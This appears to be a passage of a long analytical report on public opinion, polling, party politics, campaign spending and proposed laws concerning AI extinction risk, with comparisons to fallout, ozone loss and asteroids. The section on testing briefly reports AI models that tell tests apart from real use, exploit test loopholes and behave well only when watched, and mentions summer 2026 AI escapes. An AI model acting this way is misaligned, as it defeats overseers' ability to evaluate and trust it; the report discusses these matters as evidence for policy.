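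News reports could easily present the 41% as a figure for AI, but YouGov asked about "a technology", which could mean nuclear weapons or an engineered virus. Anyone afraid that AI will end humanity should also fear that some technology will, so the broader question should have produced a higher number than the question about AI alone. Its number was four points lower, which could be chance. If the difference is real, it resembles the car-trouble experiment, in which people overlooked causes that nobody had named.

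### How much opinion has moved

Pollsters have to repeat the same wording to measure change, but long-run, comparable data on opinions of AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* The best series on extinction began on April 3, 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs reported the result from late 2024.

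| Date | Adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November and December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March and April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten percentage points and then rose by nine. Both changes are larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. Concern ended only one point lower than it began, although in those three years AI went from writing passable essays to doing much of the work of professional programmers. The share who were *very* concerned was 19% at the start and 18% at the end. The first reading may be somewhat high, because the question came last in a short poll, after a description of the tech leaders' letter and its warning of profound risks.

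Opinion seems to have moved again by September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the share who worry at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. If everyone else fell between the two groups, the overall share was probably a little over 50%.

This allows a rough estimate of why Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) arrived at 73% when YouGov had found 45% that spring. The gap is 28 points. Part of it comes from people with no opinion, who made up 18% of YouGov's sample, where "not sure" was one of the listed answers, but only about 2% of Quinnipiac's. Leaving them out of both polls gives:

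YouGov: 45 ÷ (45 + 38) = 54%

Quinnipiac: 73 ÷ (73 + 25) = 74%

The undecided account for about 8 of the 28 points. If YouGov's total rose to a little over 50% by September, real change accounts for perhaps 5 to 10 more. The remaining 10 to 15 points would come from the wording and other differences between the two polls. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with than the claim that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. The 2023 poll supports this reading, since 76% of voters said AI could eventually pose a threat three years before Coxon resigned.

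The division is approximate, and a different guess about moderates would shift it by several points. Even so, it is enough to show that the difference between 41% in March and 73% in September does not mean a third of the country changed its mind over the summer. Answers to a question Quinnipiac asked in both months also changed little. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to the March figure, despite the escapes, the resignation and the coverage of both. But people might have become more worried about extinction without changing their answer about daily life.

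### What people fear and what they want done

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Coxon and Hubinger had warned mainly about the second. Each person could pick only one danger, so the share of Americans who fear autonomous AI could be higher than 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in a poll published on September 18 that most Americans worry that models will act on their own to harm people. In another poll that month, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

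Misuse is also the easier danger to understand. Everyone has met people with bad intentions, and can imagine a criminal using a powerful tool without a theory of how machines acquire aims. In YouGov's spring survey, 81% were concerned about misleading fake videos and audio, and 72% about AI helping to create harmful weapons. But 80% were also concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions, which is close to the core of Bostrom's argument with extinction left out. Far more people worry about that decline than about the end of the human race.

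Few people trust AI companies to handle these risks. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. This complicates insiders' role in warning the public. People may believe a warning from the industry because it goes against the industry's interest, or disbelieve it because of who gives it, and the polls don't separate these reactions.

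Most Americans want AI development to at least slow down. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% said companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Independent safety standards had 86% support, even if they delayed progress. CBS also found that people want to slow AI rather than stop it.

Support for a pause also depends on how the question is asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe, about twice the share who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its questions deserve careful reading, but the answer options alone could explain much of the difference. People asked only about a pause may support it because they have no other way to express unease. Many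 of them would probably choose slowing down if that were also an option.

### Worry, use and votes

Many people who say they are worried about AI use it anyway. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% of adults used it at least once a day, about two-thirds used it at least occasionally, and 26% never used it. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 27% never used it, down from 33% a year earlier, TechSpot reported. In the same poll, 76% trusted AI only some of the time or hardly ever. 81% wanted both a person and an AI to read medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

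People who worry about AI and still use it aren't necessarily hypocrites. Asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't put humanity at risk of extinction, and one person giving up chatbots will not stop a company from training its next model. A worried user may think the danger lies in future systems and find the present ones convenient.

More surprisingly, people who say they know AI well have been more worried than others, although familiarity usually makes a hazard less alarming on Slovic's scales. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% overall. Learning about AI may have convinced people of its power, or people who were already worried may have read more about it, but a single survey can't show which came first.

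Concern has had little weight in how people vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters held the first view and left AI off their list. By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top:

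27% − 25% = 2%

So roughly two-thirds of the 6% who put AI near the top did not think extinction was likely, and must have had other reasons. Rounding makes these small shares uncertain, but the pattern is clear enough. It is harsh to say the rest "don't care". A voter with a sick parent or overdue rent may put health care and prices first and still take extinction seriously, especially if no candidate offers a way to prevent it. The poll also came before the summer's escapes and Coxon's resignation, so AI may matter more to voters now.

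### Do stories about extinction crowd out other harms?

People who study the present harms of AI, such as biased decisions and false information, have often complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three online experiments involving 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described the damage it was already doing, or stressed its benefits. They then rated how concerned they were about various risks.

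Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. This is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry. The experiments didn't test whether one subject displaces another in institutions, which is another form of the complaint. Newspaper space, legislators' time and research budgets are limited, so this could happen even if every reader cared about both subjects. The experiments also didn't ask participants to choose between concerns, so they could raise one rating without lowering another.

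## Parties, industry and money in the AI dispute

In 2023, 45% of American conservatives and 42% of liberals told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. In between, Donald Trump returned to the presidency, tied his economic program to the AI industry and dismissed warnings about extinction.

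Americans have become polarized over AI, but how much they disagree depends on whether the question is about the danger, the companies or the rules. On some questions, most people on both sides still want the same thing.

### Danger, companies and rules

Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune reported that 17% considered it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Later that month, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes the results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. YouGov's *Many Americans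 expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) includes a question about how serious the risks are.

The table compares the left and the right on seven questions. Politico's figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. YouGov's figures on the end of humanity are for liberals and conservatives, and the rest are for Democrats and Republicans.

| View | Pollster | Left | Right | Gap in points |
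|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | Politico | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Developers should pause to reduce risks | Politico | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 77% | 53% | 24 |
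| Opposed to new data centers in their area | Annenberg | 57% | 38% | 19 |

The left is more worried on every question, but most people on the right agree that the risk is at least moderate, that AI is moving too fast and that the government has done too little. The gap between the two sides is small on whether some risk exists, but more than doubles on whether the risks are very serious.

Some press accounts overstated the agreement between the parties. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* described the party gap over regulation in the Annenberg survey as almost nothing, compared with 65 to 76 points on other issues. The gap was actually 24 points, and the larger gaps came from a different question, whether Harris would have handled an issue better than Trump. When Annenberg asked that question about AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought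 Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest on the list, but only one point smaller than the gap over drug prices. AI regulation is unusual because majorities in both parties want more of it, though support is much higher among Democrats.

Trust in the companies has divided along party lines faster. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks well-known American companies by reputation. According to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also grew for Nvidia, Meta and X, but Anthropic's was only one point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, so some people may be judging these companies by how well they get along with Trump. Reputation scores also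 cover much besides safety.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll that same month.

Trump's dismissals may explain why conservatives did not grow more worried when liberals did. But liberals may also have become more worried because they distrust companies close to Trump, or because many of them are young and fear that AI will take entry-level jobs. The polls cannot separate these explanations.

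### The race with China

Politico's pollsters also asked whether it would be acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce the risk. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split, with Trump voters especially keen to keep the American lead.

Earlier polls had suggested that voters were not interested in an AI race. In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored careful development and two in ten preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China.

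Opinion may have shifted, but the questions differed enough to account for much of the change. In the 2024 poll, caution meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which would itself protect the country from its rivals. Politico's question, unlike Fox's, included the risk that a careful country might lose its lead, and many people who wanted caution were less sure they wanted it when faced with that risk.

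People who warn about extinction fear a system nobody can control, blame companies for racing each other, and recommend slowing down. People who worry about China fear that a hostile government might get the most powerful AI first. They would blame American regulation for that, and they recommend building faster. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposes a slowdown because of this worry. Someone worried about China can accept everything the safety campaigners believe about the danger and still oppose slowing down.

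Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a voter believes that an American slowdown would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5% but raise the chance that China takes the lead from 20% to 40%. The slowdown is then worthwhile if a catastrophe is more than four times as bad as a Chinese lead:

(40 − 20) ÷ (10 − 5) = 4

Almost anyone would say that human extinction is more than four times as bad. But if the voter expects Chinese developers to build the same dangerous system anyway, so that the slowdown lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 9.9%, the catastrophe would have to be 200 times as bad. The argument is therefore mostly about whether slowing down in one country would make anyone safer, and whether China would agree to slow down too. Americans faced a similar problem with the nuclear test ban, which they supported less when they trusted Moscow less.

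Who builds AI first matters a great deal if the main danger is that a hostile government will misuse it. The China frame is weaker if the danger is that nobody can control the system, because an American lead then offers little protection unless the leader uses it to make the technology safer. The frame has the most influence when people believe they must choose between controlling AI and competing with China. When AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

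### Two campaigns funded by the industry

AI companies and their investors paid for much of the campaigning on both sides of the 2026 midterm elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its supporters argue that strict rules would protect the largest companies, which can afford to comply, and would help China. A practical argument for a single national law is that a small company could struggle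 to follow dozens of different state laws.

Public First wants binding safety rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. Its supporters argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that a company under pressure from competitors can't be relied on to hold back voluntarily. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). (The London firm that conducted Politico's poll is a separate organization with the same name.)

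Each side accuses the other of pursuing profit while claiming to act on principle. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it. Safety campaigners accuse the investors behind Leading the Future of trying to buy a Congress that won't regulate them. Both charges are plausible. New rules might slow Anthropic's competitors, and investors in AI would lose money if the rules slowed every company.

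Neither charge shows who is right about the danger. Rules would bind Anthropic too, and someone who sincerely expects AI to cure diseases would also want to stop laws that delay it. Still, Anthropic's position has become harder to explain. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that it was warning of existential risk while planning what she called the largest such sale in history. In a Politico poll about industry leaders who say AI could kill everyone, about half of Americans thought the leaders believed it, and 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful.

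Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, think the problem is who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups set out to defeat candidates and to make taking the industry's money embarrassing.

### What the money bought

Reported spending totals vary with what each source counts. Gage puts spending by AI super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favor stronger rules. Stan gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. A widely repeated figure of $250 million includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

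The groups that wanted more regulation outspent the industry's groups by about 60%, at least in the spending on candidates that Gage counted. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts all outside spending on House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, so the $79 million in AI money was only about 2% of the total.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City that June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was no friendlier to the industry.

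In November Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general election races it had entered. Its largest expenditure was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other general election spending went to candidates in safe seats. White explains how spending on safe seats can inflate a success rate. The main cryptocurrency super PAC, for example, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones, then advertised a success rate of about 92%.

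Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together appeared to do much better. All ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost, or eleven if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted, is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

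Public First supported candidates from both parties, so its results offer a rough way to separate the effect of party from the effect of the group's support. All four Democrats Gage lists won, and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had decided these races, the Republicans should have done better. The comparison is far from perfect, since the districts differed and there were few of them, but it suggests that a candidate's party mattered much more than the group's support.

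Both sides still claimed that voters agreed with them. In *The pro-human movement is winning*, Kleinman (2026) treated the results as a success for the Future of Life Institute's cause. Before the vote, industry groups had argued that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused.

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found some truth in both positions. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, less than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important one for their vote, while 22% named the economy. Yet in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both results can hold because a voter who names one issue as most important can still count many others as major factors. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing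 AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

The campaigns evidently thought AI would influence some voters. The House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. But the committee's messages more often attacked Republicans for giving tax breaks to data center developers.

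### Votes against data centers

In November, voters decided 41 local measures, nearly half of them in Ohio, on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. They sided against the industry on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota. According to a report by the news site Semafor, quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), some measures banned data centers or paused construction, and others targeted a specific project. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large operators that want tax breaks.

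These votes don't show what people think about the risk of extinction, because someone could vote for a ban purely to keep the electricity bill down, because AI threatens a job, or out of dislike for the companies' owners. A data center can affect the local electricity supply, use a lot of water, make noise and take up farmland, and it employs few people once it is built. In the Annenberg survey, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs and 14% expected a good one. A local ban would also do little to prevent a catastrophe, because the developer can build in another county.

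The 40-to-1 score also overstates how united Americans are, because measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. In Annenberg's national sample, 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and the rest had no preference. Opposition had probably grown by the fall. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers.

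Politicians are more divided over data centers than over other parts of AI policy. *Newsweek* scored every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Rouhandeh reports that overall AI scores were mixed within both parties, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Whatever the voters' reasons, the measures could slow AI down. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. That would slow AI more than any safety law now in force in the United States. But the bans would not require anyone to test a model or report an escape, and companies could respond by building abroad.

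### Whether to take sides

People who want stronger AI laws disagree about how to work with the parties. Public First supports candidates from both parties because it wants each to treat the issue as its own. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together would rather make the Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry.

The argument for working with both parties is that voters take cues from their own party's leaders. Conservatives could see from Ronald Reagan's support for the ozone treaty that it was safe to agree with environmentalists, but Americans had no comparable signal on COVID-19. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans may come to oppose it out of party loyalty, and the next Republican majority could repeal whatever the Democrats pass.

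Partisan campaigners can reasonably argue that an issue gets more attention when one party can use it against the other, and that AI safety has lacked attention, since so few voters rank it as their top issue. Most Republican voters already want more regulation, so attacking a candidate who opposes it could win some of them over. Republican politicians may also follow Trump on AI whatever the campaigners do, in which case a polite approach gains nothing.

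So far the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Conservatives were about as worried about extinction in September 2026 as in 2023, so they have not obviously reacted against liberals' growing alarm. But the escapes and the insiders' warnings came in the same months, and might have raised conservatives' concern if the issue had seemed less partisan. The election left Public First with few new Republican allies. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the Democratic Party to split over AI because many different kinds of Democrats won.

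Hiscott and Hendrycks describe another debate among safety advocates, over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible ones stay in the lead. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wants Anthropic or OpenAI to stop first, even if the others continue. Those who want a responsible leader reply that less careful companies would then take the lead, which is also the argument made about China.

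Britain's main parties have not divided over AI. The Conservative government that hosted the 2023 summit on AI safety also founded an institute to test advanced models. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* still describes growing public concern after the warnings of September 2026. But the agreement between the parties has been easy to keep. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and has not passed them, so British companies have had little to fight.

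### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the newsletter Transformer. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They would leave stronger state laws in place, although what Leading the Future most wants from a federal law is for it to override them.

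| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

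Trahan and Schiff are Democrats. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced.

The argument about allies matters because a safety law would need Republican votes in the new Congress. On the morning after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so even then a safety law would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republicans in the House.

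## Which lessons hold for AI

Supporters and opponents of AI laws both cite earlier dangers. Supporters point to the ozone treaty as a model of cooperation, and opponents can point to the swine flu program as a warning against acting on a guess. AI resembles each earlier hazard in some ways, so people can find a precedent for nearly any policy. The table compares all six hazards on seven points that affected what the public believed or what governments could do.

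| | Fallout | Ozone loss | Nuclear winter | Asteroids | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people measure the harm? | Exposure, in milk and teeth | Yes, ozone overhead | No | The orbit, years ahead | Yes, cases and deaths | Abilities, in tests |
| Can people picture the mechanism? | Yes, from grass to milk to child | Yes, a hole in a shield | Yes, smoke hiding the sun | Yes | Infection yes, doubling no | Mostly as killer robots |
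| Is there a trusted assessor? | No, the AEC also ran the tests | Yes, joint panels | No, experts split | Yes, NASA and its partners | At first, then trust split by party | Several, none accepted by all |
| Do experts agree on the odds? | No | Roughly, after 1988 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a cheap remedy? | Yes, testing underground | Yes, substitutes | No | For the search | For preparation, not for lockdowns | Not for the worst case |
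| Who benefits from the source? | Nuclear-armed governments | Makers and users of CFCs | Nuclear-armed governments | Nobody | Mostly nobody | Companies, investors and users |
| Must rivals cooperate? | Yes | Yes, though acting alone also paid | Yes | Seldom | Yes, to share samples | Yes, if the danger is losing control |

### Test scores in place of teeth

The Baby Tooth Survey impressed people because it gave parents a number about children like their own. The closest equivalent for AI is the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It is presented as an accessible summary that cuts through hype, which is roughly what the St. Louis committee wanted for fallout.

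People can understand some AI test results without technical knowledge. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the hardest simulated company network the institute had built, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model never succeeded.

The institute also publishes a trend. It estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can finish on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the two rates multiply the length by:

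2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

The comparison with teeth is reasonable because each kind of evidence settles one step of a longer argument. The teeth showed that strontium had entered children's bodies, but scientists still argued about whether such small amounts were harmful. Similarly, test results show what a model can do, but people can still argue about whether it ever will.

But models may act differently when tested, whereas strontium decays at the same rate whether or not anyone measures it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. Passing a test of ability is therefore better evidence than failing one, since a model that fails may be able to do more than it showed. In a test of good behavior, a failure is the better evidence, because a model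 may behave well only when it detects a test.

The conditions of a test can also make a result look worse than it is. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security staff were defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows a large jump in ability, but not that a customer using the public version could break into a real company. A headline that leaves out these conditions can mislead readers, much as the Pittsburgh headlines about fallout did.

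AI tests also become less useful as models improve. A picocurie meant the same thing in 1951 and 1964, so researchers could put fallout readings from both years on one graph. Once models pass a test every time, it can't measure further progress, and the institute has to build a harder one whose scores don't continue the old series.

The institute also depends on companies for access to the models they own. Families owned the teeth, and no government could have withheld them. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that Washington at one point asked American companies to withhold new models from the British testers, but had dropped the request by October 2026.

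The most relevant number for the fear of extinction may be how much AI research AI itself does. The AI Security Institute (2026) addressed this in a November 29 letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary on the letter, highlights two of its figures. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said that for each day its researchers worked, they directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year.

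These figures bear directly on the old argument that a machine could design a better machine. But the companies do the counting themselves, and each decides what "led" means. If an outside body used the same definition and method at every company, its count might be more useful to the public than another test score. The counting would need to begin soon, because the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that progress sped up by automated research could outpace people's ability to measure it.

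### Odds that nobody can calculate

The three centers that calculated the odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth all used the same physics. When the odds peaked, the highest estimate was only about 1.3 times the lowest.

Estimates of extinction from AI differ far more. Mandel cites a forecasting tournament, run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record on short-range questions, gave 0.38%:

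3 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 8

The AI experts also disagreed among themselves more than the other groups did. The participants had months to persuade each other, but their views hardly changed. Nobody could say what observation would settle the question about AI, whereas a few more nights at a telescope would have settled the one about the asteroid.

The tournament took place in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so that July, and the superforecasters were further off. This suggests that skill at forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to AI, though it doesn't show that the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was too low.

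In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a larger survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to its *FAQ*, the group randomly assigned people one of three questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat just by asking about it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part for roughly this reason.

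AI Impacts can fairly reply that the result doesn't depend on one oddly worded question. But all three versions asked about extinction, so comparing them can't answer Dietterich's objection. The comparison also shows that the numbers are unreliable. The question about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI produced the 10% figure, and the questions about extinction caused by AI in any way produced the 5%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

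Forecasters agree much more about smaller AI disasters than about extinction, so the claim that "experts disagree about AI risk" depends heavily on which risk is meant. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, gives forecasts of the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Industrial accidents and cyberattacks offer something like a reference class for such an event, but extinction has none.

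Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that the estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because neither past cases nor a tested theory supports them. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that an invention changes the world only as fast as people can reorganize their work around it, which has usually taken decades. They think people can keep control by deciding how much power to give AI systems, and that governments do better to make society resilient than to rely entirely on preventing one imagined catastrophe.

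Some of the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* supports Narayanan and Kapoor. When the report appeared, leading systems still failed at some simple tasks, and national studies in Denmark and the United States had found no effect of AI on overall employment. But people have also taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. The harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies are among the fastest adopters. If AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, slow change at hospitals and insurers hardly matters. They could reply that research has its own bottlenecks, and the institute's primer also says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

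### A Torino Scale for AI

An official scale is most useful when people decide in advance what each level will trigger. Kofler, in *Near Earth Asteroids*, describes how this worked for the asteroid 2024 YR4 in January 2025. A 1% chance of impact was the threshold for warning every UN member state. Another threshold, for asteroids wider than 50 meters that might hit within 50 years, brought in an advisory group of 20 space agencies. Officials had set both thresholds years before astronomers discovered the asteroid.

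AI companies have built something similar. In 2025, 12 of them published or updated documents on how they will manage risk as their models improve. In its document, OpenAI names two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical", and calls for stronger safeguards at each. According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated High for AI self-improvement. A company that commits itself this way has at least begun to say what evidence would change its plan, which is what Russell Alexander asked the swine flu advisers in 1976.

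These levels are a poor substitute for the Torino Scale as a public warning, though. OpenAI's level describes only what a model could do without safeguards and, unlike a Torino number, doesn't indicate how likely the harm is. OpenAI also grades its own product by its own rules. It rewrote them in 2025, dropping two lower levels and no longer tracking persuasion as a category of risk. Anthropic uses different levels, modeled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, so a newspaper reader has no way to compare the two companies' ratings.

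Nearly every asteroid that gets a rating above 0 goes back to 0 as astronomers learn more, and the official wording prepares people for this. AI models keep getting more capable, however, so their ratings on a scale of ability would mostly go up. People might panic at each new level or stop paying attention.

A scale that rates events after they happen would avoid the problem of unknown odds. The International Atomic Energy Agency rates nuclear accidents from 0 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took a first step toward a scale for AI in 2024, when it defined an "AI incident", a "serious AI incident" and an "AI disaster", as well as a "hazard", an event that could have caused harm. Such a scale could have helped people judge how serious the escapes of summer 2026 were.

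Such a scale would have weaknesses too. Japan raised its rating of the Fukushima accident from 4 to 5 and then to 7 within about a month, which made the accident seem to be getting worse when the estimate was only getting better. A scale that rates past events also can't warn anyone about the first disaster of a new kind. To provide that warning, governments would need to agree on how dangerous a model must be to require action. Bengio and colleagues write that such thresholds are still difficult to assess.

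### A panel without a treaty

The joint ozone assessment of 1985 stopped delegates from quoting one national report against another. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has the same purpose. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from people nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The countries include China but not the United States, although American researchers helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta reviewed it. An ozone panel without the American government would have had much less influence in 1987.

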